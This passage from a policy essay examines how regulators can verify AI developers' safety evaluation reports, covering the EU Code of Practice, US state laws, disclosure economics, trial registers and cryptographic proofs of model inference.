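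Signatories test their own models and file a Model Report with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public may get only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

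The Code's safety chapter, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers much of what was missing from the voluntary reports discussed in earlier sections. A Model Report must describe the versions on the market and how they differ in risk. It must explain how the developer elicited the model's abilities, and compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the fully elicited model. It must also give the reasons for judging the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Stating these conditions is close to giving the expiry date that Staufer and colleagues looked for and did not find.

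The Code requires developers to report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". If the virology model had scored 58, 61 and 63 per cent under three sets of instructions, the developer could not honestly report only the 58. But the developer decides which results are relevant, and the AI Office would need a log of every run to notice a missing result.

The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the virology model refused 40 of the 500 questions, five random samples would include a refusal only about a third of the time, while 50 would almost certainly include one. The AI Office may ask for a sufficiently large number of samples, and it has good reason to do so for every test of this kind.

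Besides the report, signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model's release. They also keep track of their processes and key decisions, and give all of this to the AI Office on request. This is the nearest thing to a use record in any of these regimes. A serious weakness is that a company need not keep the information about processes and decisions in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. A record assembled afterwards can be accurate, but it gives little assurance that it is complete.

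The Code also requires a signatory to update its report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further training and an increase in the computing a model uses to answer, the two changes at issue in the Deep Think dispute. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the changed model. It must in any case send an update on its most capable models every six months, unless nothing has changed, a stronger model is less than a month away or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

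### When a signatory can do without outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires testing by outside evaluators as well as the company's own tests. The evaluators must be independent of the company in finances, operations and management. They get access, time and computing on the same terms as internal teams, and where appropriate they can test the model versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests, whereas outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without express permission. This solves part of the mutual privacy problem, but evaluators still cannot easily confirm that a company complies.

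Companies promise less in their own safety frameworks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as using them "when available and feasible".

One of the Code's two exceptions to Appendix 3.5 lets a company go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The exception is reasonable in a field with few evaluators, and the AI Office can check whether the search took place.

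The other exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not raise any materially different risk scenarios, and its scores on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities must not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin. The company must also not know of any other difference that could materially increase the risk. Any of the company's earlier models can serve as the reference if it went through the full process, or if it was on the market before the Code appeared and there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

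The company runs those light benchmarks itself. If it elicits the new model's abilities poorly, the low score can exempt the model from outside evaluation that might have produced a higher one. To reduce this risk, the Code requires rigorous tests, a wide safety margin and a justification for the exemption in the company's report. Exempted models would be a good place for an inspector to start looking for weak testing.

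### Powers and penalties in the EU

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require the company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Lawfare adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the largest fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

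A company can be fined just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, and Article 101 of the Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can therefore fine a company for a false report without proving that the model was dangerous. But it must first discover that the report was false, and a company that never recorded its abandoned runs has little evidence to hand over.

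The Commission intends to use these powers only when "technical compliance dialogues" are not enough. This approach may get more information out of companies than the threat of fines would, but it also means that outsiders will see little of what the AI Office learns.

### State laws in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. Developers choose the tests and run them on their own models, and when a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and states how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of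 Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company also faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the legal definition of a violation is unclear. A vague framework is hard to violate, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove precise promises.

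New York adopted a similar law, and Illinois became the third state to do so when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 in early July 2026. The bill closely follows the other two laws in its definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes the bill as requiring a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

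Illinois went further than the other states by requiring an independent audit every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, which gives developers time to build compliance programmes, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

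Charnock and colleagues quote the audit clause, which calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. This may involve reading the test logs and comparing them with the company's report, but the clause does not oblige the auditor to rerun the virology questions or judge whether 60 per cent was a sensible threshold. The public may also learn few details, since the act exempts some of the information from the state's freedom of information law.

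| | EU, under the Code | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer and, with two exceptions, outside evaluators | The developer | The developer |
| What it must report | A Model Report to the AI Office | A public framework and release reports, and risk summaries to the state | Much the same as in California |
| Is it optional? | Signing the Code is, obeying the Act is not | No | No, from 2027 |
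| Outside checks | The AI Office can demand documents and access to the model | No yearly audit | A yearly audit of compliance from 2028 |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The difference in fines grows with company size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes, while 3 per cent of its turnover is $1.5 billion. Such a company will probably worry more about the publicity from an American case than about the fine.

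### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Outside the United States and China, binding rules of this kind are rare. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026 and found 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI or checking claims about it. About two thirds of these (90) rely on self-assessment. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some provisions count in both groups because they offer a choice.

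Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act on AI. The Korean article is a borderline case. It covers "AI business operators", which include companies that merely use a model, and the same paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

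Where governments require independent checks, they have mostly borrowed them from other fields. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants licensed financial firms to have outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, and Dubai's financial centre certifies AI systems under its data protection rules. Neither arrangement was designed to find out what a general-purpose model can do. Safety testing appears in 21 provisions, but most don't specify the benchmark, the threshold or what counts as failure. Only two provisions include tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is what the virology score is meant to indicate.

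Results often stay with whoever produced them. Schwab and colleagues also looked at provisions on assessing systemic risk. Fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority, and about 65 per cent expressly do not.

A count of provisions is a crude measure of a government's influence. Thirteen of Australia's 25 come from the state of New South Wales, and a sentence in a strategy document counts as much as an article of law. Informal pressure can also make up for a lack of law. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan also makes testing a condition of selling generative AI to the government, with a second check after any major update to the model. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests advanced models in depth, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it cannot compel a change. Chile,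 Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills that would bind developers, but none has passed.

### Who decides what a score means

Every regime described here leaves developers to set their own thresholds. Under the EU Code, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present abilities. The signatory then explains why staying within these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. The AI Office can object to the explanation, but it does not set thresholds itself.

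Stelling and colleagues describe a complete threshold. The developer first states the probability and severity of harm it is prepared to risk. It then chooses a measure of danger and a measure of protection, and sets the level of protection required once the danger reaches a certain level. For the virology model, a score of 60 per cent might require safeguards that block 99 per cent of a set of dangerous requests. If the developer cannot build such safeguards, it stops development or release until it can.

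Few companies have written anything so definite. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and many of their thresholds depend on terms such as "severe" that cannot be measured. A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so better frameworks were already possible when the study appeared in December 2025.

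Companies might fairly dispute some of the choices behind the marks. AI developers have had a few years to write such policies, while the nuclear industry has had decades. Stelling and colleagues also graded written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. The specific omissions are more informative than the totals. Many frameworks say the company "may consider" a pause, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

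These omissions matter most when a result is close. The virology model scored 58 per cent against a threshold of 60, with a standard error of 2.2 points. A developer that simply compared the two numbers would pass the model, but one that wanted to be 95 per cent confident that the model's true score was below 60 would need a result of about 56 or less, and would fail it. The EU Code requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later improvements in the model, so a signatory would have to defend simply comparing the numbers, but the Code leaves the size of the margin to the company.

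Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a rule to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax the safeguards it requires for its own models if another company releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It promised to confirm first that the situation had changed, announce any adjustment, make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

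OpenAI's reasoning is partly persuasive, because a safeguard prevents less harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But OpenAI itself judges whether its conditions are met, and how far the standard can fall then depends on the least careful competitor. Stelling and colleagues, who found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors in this way, warn that standards could weaken collectively as a result.

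They also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat. The newer rules help with this. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. In the EU, signatories send the AI Office each update, unredacted, within five business days of approving it. An institution with both versions can at least check whether a company moved a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it.

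### Late and missing reports

Before these rules took effect, developers decided for themselves when a model needed a report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. A Google executive explained the delay by calling the release "experimental" and said the company had already tested the model's safety.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said it would not get one because it was not a frontier model, meaning that it did not advance the state of the art. That may have been right, since OpenAI already had models that were stronger in some respects, but readers needed test results to judge the claim. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without a safety evaluation and published one only in September, in the supplementary material of a paper in Nature. DeepSeek could not have given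 the same reason as OpenAI, because R1 was among the strongest open-weight models of its time.

Google's and OpenAI's answers both depended on how a release is classified. The newer rules leave less room for this kind of argument but don't rule it out. In California, the size of the training run and the developer's revenue determine who must report, and both could be checked. Under the EU Code, a company that claims a model is no riskier than an older one must support the claim with benchmark scores and a written justification. The argument can also be applied to updates, as when Google initially answered that Deep Think ran on a model it had already tested. Under the Code, such an answer would depend on whether the update had materially undermined the earlier safety case, and Google would be the first to judge that.

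## What an institution can infer when reporting is optional

Even under the EU Code, a developer judges which of its results are relevant, and in most countries it is allowed to report nothing. If a company releases a model without a virology score, it may not have run the test, or it may have run it and disliked the result, and the institution has to decide what to infer. Economists have studied this kind of problem since about 1980, mostly in cases where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. They model both reporting and not reporting as choices by an interested party.

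### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller must not lie but may be vague or say nothing. A seller who promises at least six apples must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would earn more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, a seller who promises nothing has an empty box.

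Suppose five AI developers have tested their models and each has a different safety grade from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. Each developer can prove its grade, and the institution assumes that each silent developer has the silent group's average grade. If all five stay silent, the institution assumes grade 3, so the developers with grades 4 and 5 do better by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the developer with grade 3 publishes. The average of the last two is 1.5, so the developer with grade 2 publishes. Only the developer with grade 1 is still silent, so the institution can infer its grade.

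Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result more generally. Let x be everything the seller knows, r(x) the report that the seller chooses to make, and θ the quality of the product. The seller could always hand over x itself, so the chosen report must leave the buyer at least as impressed:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.

Averaged over all possible x, both sides equal E[θ], the quality the buyer expected before hearing anything, because a rational buyer's estimates are right on average. If the left side were larger for some results that can occur, its average would be larger too. So the two sides must be equal, and the report leaves out nothing that matters to the buyer.

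If AI developers behaved like this, institutions would need little more than a law against lying, such as California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers would voluntarily publish all but their worst results, and the use record would matter much less.

But the argument depends on strong assumptions. The developer must be able to prove its result at no cost, and the institution must be able to treat a silent developer badly. Grossman's buyers pay less, whereas an agency with no power over a release can only think less of the company. The institution must also know that the developer has a result. Milgrom points out that the buyer in the model can verify both facts about the product and the statement "I have reported everything I know". For an AI developer, verifying that statement would take a complete use record.

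Developers do not seem to expect readers to punish omissions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. The outsiders gave 16.6 per cent of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length, and the developers gave none. Some settings may have been lost when the researchers collected the data, but a developer that expected readers to assume the worst would make its settings easy to find.

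### When the institution cannot tell whether a test took place

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. Dye's explanation drops one of the premises above and assumes that investors are unsure whether the manager has any such information, and that a manager who has none cannot prove it.

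Let q be the probability the institution assigns to an AI developer having run the test. A developer that ran it has a result x that it can prove, and x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Let t be the quality the institution assigns to a developer that reports nothing. A developer publishes a result above t and withholds one below t.

The silent group therefore contains two kinds of developer. A share 1 − q of all developers never ran the test, and their average quality is 1/2. A share qt ran it and scored below t, and their average is t/2. The institution's estimate has to match the average of the whole group:

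t = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

A fraction √(1 − q) of developers stay silent, and a fraction 1 − √(1 − q) of those are hiding a result.

| Probability q that the developer ran the test | Results that stay hidden | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
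|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | Below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | Below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | None | None | None |

If the institution thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer ran the test (q = 0.5), it treats a developer that withholds a result of 0.05 as if it had scored 0.41. Greater certainty that the test took place helps only slowly, and even an institution that is 99 per cent sure never sees the worst 9 per cent of results, which are the ones it most needs. The institution's estimates are right on average, but it cannot tell a bad result from a missing one. For example, at q = 0.9 it gives a developer that never ran the test the same estimate, 0.24, as developers that are hiding bad results.

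When the institution knows that the test took place (q = 1), the hidden range disappears, because it can infer the result from the developer's silence. This places no new duty on the developer and does not require the institution to see the score.

Occasional checks would go some of the way. Suppose that an inspector finds out with probability s whether the developer ran the test, but never learns the score. If the inspector finds that a silent developer has a result, the institution assigns it the average hidden result, t/2. The threshold is then the solution of

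t = s × t/2 + (1 − s) × m,

where m is the average of the silent group, calculated as before. At q = 0.5, an inspector who succeeds half the time lowers the threshold from 0.41 to 0.28, and one who succeeds nine times in ten lowers it to 0.08. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds the same pattern in a model of investors bidding for a firm, which withholds less the likelier they are to know whether it has information.

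q depends on the test. DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, CAISI's unpublished benchmark, so its absence from DeepSeek's report was not evidence of a low score. The absence of ARC-AGI-2 was better evidence of the low score that CAISI later found, because part of that test is public and other companies report their scores on it. For most tests, an institution has much less information about whether the developer ran them. According to *PREP-Eval*, a procedure for AI evaluations proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, recent system cards from the largest developers give very limited information on whether the company ran other benchmarks and left them out.

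Even if an institution knows that a test took place, it may not be able to infer a bad result from silence if tests are sometimes inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who announces good results and stays silent after bad ones, so buyers cannot tell a bad product from an inconclusive test. Tests of AI models can plausibly be inconclusive for many reasons, such as faulty software or a model that refused too many questions. The institution then also needs to know how the run ended.

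### Choosing which results to show

A developer usually has several results to choose from. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of information, much like a policymaker with little time for long reports. The seller shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a developer runs 20 equally demanding safety tests and reports the three in which its model refused 99, 97 and 95 per cent of dangerous requests. An institution that knows about the other 17 can assume that the model refused 95 per cent or less in each. An institution that does not know how many tests there were cannot make this correction. Milgrom suggests studying a seller whose N the buyer cannot verify, but does not do so.

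*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this kind of choice, in which a sender picked verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. The results mostly followed the theory, and selecting favourable evidence distorted communication more than withholding evidence did. An earlier version of the paper (2024) also reported two departures from the theory. A minority of senders revealed more than predicted, and some receivers partly overlooked that the evidence had been selected. Professional regulators may be warier than people in an experiment, but the unravelling argument holds only if every reader is wary.

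A developer can also decide how much detail a test will produce. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who designs a test that yields evidence only some of the time, and who can pretend to have obtained none. If the test seldom yields evidence, the sender prefers one that shows only whether quality is above or below some line. A report that a virology score was "below the threshold" has the same form. But the developer in that case has an exact score of 58 per cent and has chosen to leave it out, so an institution reasoning like Grossman's buyers would assume the score was 59.9 per cent.

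### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Compulsory disclosure could stop firms from hiding bad results by staying silent, but it can also give them less reason to gather costly information than they have when disclosure is voluntary. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) summarises this finding by economists including Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994).

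The model above shows why. Under a strict duty to disclose, a silent developer must not have tested, so the institution assigns it the average quality of 0.5. A developer that tests has to publish whatever it finds, which also averages 0.5. It gains nothing by testing, so it will not pay for a test if it cares only about how the institution treats it. If disclosure is voluntary, the developer can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, so testing raises its expected treatment by (1 − t)²/2. The gain is 0.17 at q = 0.5 and 0.29 at q = 0.9, where the institution treats silence more harshly.

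A register that shows only who has tested creates the same problem, because it lets a developer prove that it has no result. The institution can avoid this by requiring the test as well as the result, as the EU Code does for its four named risks, or by refusing to treat an untested model as average. Developers also have their own reasons to test, since they can fix a fault only if they find it. The objection therefore matters most for tests that no rule requires, for example when a company's researchers suspect a new kind of danger and must decide whether to investigate.

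Herresthal shows that private testing can help a regulator even if tests cost nothing. In the model, a company can test a product until a deadline, when the regulator decides whether the product stays on sale. Both want to keep a safe product and withdraw a dangerous one, but the regulator requires a higher probability of safety to keep it on sale. Testing may prove the product safe or dangerous, and the longer it proves neither, the less likely the product seems to be safe. If the regulator can watch the tests, a company with low standards stops once further inconclusive results would lead the regulator to withdraw the product. If the company can test privately, it continues until the deadline and reveals any proof of danger, and the product is then withdrawn.

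Private testing benefits both the company and the regulator if the regulator starts out willing to keep the product on sale and the company's standard is far enough below the regulator's. If the standards are closer, the company would have tested until the deadline even without secrecy, so secrecy only lets it hide inconclusive results, and the regulator is worse off. The regulator also loses if it starts out mildly inclined to withdraw the product. Secrecy makes no difference if the regulator is so strict that it insists on seeing evidence, or if the company would withdraw the product after inconclusive tests. These comparisons assume that the company and the regulator settle into the pattern of behaviour that suits the company best.

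Suppose a regulator is 80 per cent sure that a model is safe and requires 70 per cent. Testing until the deadline proves safety for 86 per cent of safe models and danger for 63 per cent of unsafe ones. Without proof either way, the regulator's confidence falls to about 60 per cent. By Herresthal's formulas, private testing helps both sides if the company's own standard is a 48 per cent chance of safety or less, and hurts the regulator if that standard is between 48 and 60 per cent. If the company's standard is 40 per cent, the regulator does best by seeing the full test history about half the time, at random.

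This is a serious argument against making every test visible, and AI regulators do usually start out willing to let a system be sold. But in Herresthal's model, private testing helps the regulator only if the company would act on proof of danger. A company that would sell its AI system whatever it found has no reason to look. The company in Herresthal's model also chooses how much to test, so a rule that fixes the amount of testing removes most of the advantage of secrecy.

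### Silence for reasons of security

A developer may keep quiet because a detailed result would help attackers or competitors. Suppose that results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that everyone knows the developer has one, and that publishing it does the developer harm c, measured on the same scale as quality. If developers with results below t stay silent, the institution will assume that a silent developer has the average of those results, t/2. A developer with a result of exactly t is indifferent between publishing and silence when t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. Harm of 0.1 is therefore enough to keep the worst fifth of results unpublished, and the institution cannot tell whether a silent developer is protecting security or hiding a poor score.

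Most of the disadvantages of reporting come from publicity, so a developer that can file confidentially has a much weaker excuse for leaving something out. An agency should therefore be more suspicious of a gap in a confidential filing than the public should be of a gap in a system card. Some information is safe to publish. Publishing a virology score of 58 per cent does not help anyone learn about viruses, although criminals might use a very high score to choose a model.

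### What happened with drug trials

Drug companies also test their own products and report to people who rely on the results. In the United States, they must register the trials they intend to use for drug approval with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the regulator knows how many trials there were even if doctors do not. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what appeared in medical journals.

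The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and only three appeared in line with the FDA's view. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94 per cent, looked positive, while the FDA considered only 51 per cent of all the trials positive.

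Turner and colleagues could not tell how often companies had withheld results and how often journals had rejected them. Either way, the unravelling did not happen. Companies could prove their results, but doctors did not know that there had been 74 trials, so they could not count the missing ones against the companies. The FDA knew about all 74 and could weigh them.

Registration has spread since then. Some countries require it, and some leading journals publish only trials that researchers registered in advance, according to LIMSWiki's *Clinical trials registry*. Registration seems to have discouraged researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25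 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome beforehand. Other things changed in those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Registration has been less successful at getting results reported. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to post results under US law. Sponsors had posted results on time for about 41 per cent of the trials and at all for 64 per cent, and the regulator had not yet fined anyone. Herresthal adds that companies often fail to carry out the studies that regulators request after approving a drug, or do not release everything they find. But because the register lists the trials, outsiders can now count those with missing results and name the sponsors. They could not do this for the 22 missing antidepressant trials without the FDA's files.

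### What a register of AI evaluations would record

A register for AI would combine preregistration with a log of runs. The log would show that a result exists, so the institution could count not reporting it against the developer. Most of the register's entries would also appear in a use record. The table adds when the developer would file each entry and what the institution could infer from it.

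| Entry | When the developer files it | What the institution can infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, test and settings | Before the first run | Whether the score belongs to the model on sale |
| Planned number of runs and the decision rule | Before the first run | Whether the threshold came before the score |
| Start of each run | As the run starts | That a result should follow |
| Score, or the reason the run failed | By a fixed deadline | Which results are missing, and how many runs were inconclusive |
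| Changes to the plan, with reasons | Before the next run | Whether earlier scores shaped later tests |
| Other uses of the questions | As they happen | Whether the developer fitted the model to the test |

Recording the start of each run has the same effect as q = 1 in the model. The entries need not be public, and a regulator could keep the settings confidential. Developers test every few versions of a model automatically, so software would have to record the start and end of each run instead of staff filling in forms. Developers could sensibly begin with the tests used to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards.

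*AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends that governments keep national registers of the most advanced models, with information on their design, size, computing power and training data. An institution could use such a register to see which models exist, and therefore which ones have no evaluation results. Carro and colleagues propose that evaluators file a time-stamped plan, publicly or privately, before collecting data, and complete the entry afterwards, explaining any changes. They leave setting up the repository to others. They say the procedure is poorly suited to very short deadlines, exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods, which covers much of what a developer does in the weeks before a release.

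Changes to a plan are normal and need not be suspicious. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) registered its evaluation settings before running anything, logged 147 amendments, kept every negative result and halted four defective launches. The log lets readers judge changes they would otherwise not know about.

Hardly anyone registers AI evaluations yet. Reuel and colleagues' collection of 635 benchmarks included a field for a link to an advance registration, and it was empty for all of them. Journals cannot require registration from companies that publish their own system cards. In August 2026, DIA Global Forum's *Accelerating AI Trust by Establishing Outcomes in Clinical Trials Registry* called for a voluntary register of how AI performs in clinical trials. The same article credits legal mandates, not goodwill, with getting negative drug results onto the public record,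 which is a reason to doubt that failures would be reported to a voluntary register.

PRML, a working tool from a small Estonian company, lets anyone check that a test plan has not changed since it was timestamped. A developer writes nine facts about a planned test into a file, software computes a short fingerprint of the file, and an independent service stamps the fingerprint with the time. The tool's creator describes it in *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, on the funding site Manifund, and so has an interest in showing that it is needed. According to the page, a reader could work out the rule for passing in only three of 29 published case studies from a Singaporean testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass marks. At the end of August 2026 no customer had paid for the tool, and one assurance firm had objected that its own assessment plans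 already fix the criteria before testing.

AI tests are also much easier to hide than drug trials. A drug trial needs patients, hospitals and an ethics committee, so many people outside the company know about it. A developer can run 500 virology questions in an afternoon without telling anyone. Similarly, Vaccaro (2026) argues that repeating an experiment with AI agents is so easy that researchers can readily exploit their freedom of choice, and others can hardly detect it. PRML's time stamp does not stop a company from running the test first and registering its plan afterwards. A company could also register ten plans and reveal only the one that worked, unless the register listed them all. PRML's creator says the tool's main remaining technical gap is the lack of a standard link between the registered plan and evidence from the run itself.

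## Proving that a test was run with cryptography and secure hardware

A registered plan records what a developer meant to do, but the institution still has to take the run itself on trust. Cryptography and secure hardware can supply evidence about the run. A report that the virology model scored 58 per cent makes at least four claims that an institution might want proved:

- The score came from the stated computation, meaning that the developer put these 500 questions through the model with these settings and counted the answers correctly.
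- The model is the one named in the report and, ideally, the one on sale.
- The questions stayed secret from the developer.
- No other runs took place.

Most of the methods below use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing a single weight in a model's file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. A developer that publishes H(w), the hash of its weights, has committed to one model without revealing it. If the test and the public service both produce evidence tied to the same H(w), they used the same weights.

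### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to test scores. The developer proves that it holds weights with hash H(w) that give answer y to question x.

Random checks let someone verify a calculation without repeating all of it. Suppose somebody claims that multiplying two n × n matrices A and B gives C, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime p. Recomputing the product takes about n³ steps by the usual method. The checker can instead pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² steps. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides agree with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a prime near 2³¹. Language models consist largely of matrix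 multiplications, and proof systems extend this idea to the rest of their arithmetic and to numbers the checker cannot see, such as the model's weights.

South and colleagues built a system in which the developer first converts the model into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation is right. Software turns this list into a large key for making proofs and a small key for checking them. The developer runs the model on the test as usual, then makes a proof for each answer with the weights as a secret input. The checker verifies the proofs, confirms that the hash of the weights, H(w), is the same in all of them and compares the answers with the correct ones. An additional proof can show the accuracy without revealing the individual answers. Customers can later challenge the developer to prove that a reply they received came from the same weights.

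Cryptographic proofs of a model's outputs took too much time and storage to be practical in 2024. For nanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, one inference took 2,781 seconds to prove and 2.69 seconds to check, and the proving key filled 219 gigabytes. At that rate, proving 500 one-token answers would take 16 days, even though the model is far too small to answer virology questions correctly.

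### Which models are feasible now

Proofs now cover models more than a million times larger. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the developer needs a single graphics processor (GPU) for a model with 32 billion parameters. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic published in November 2026, handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The table's FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and those for an earlier system, zkLLM, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

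| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT (0.00025 billion parameters) | One inference | 2,781 s | 2.7 s |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 (7 billion) | One inference | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on average | 17 s |

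FlashProve makes the virology test practical. If each of the 500 questions fills the 1,024-token window, the developer must process 512,000 tokens, which takes about 78 minutes on one GPU at 110 tokens a second. Checking the proofs takes about two and a half hours on an ordinary processor. By default a proof covers a single generated token, which is enough for a question answered with a letter.

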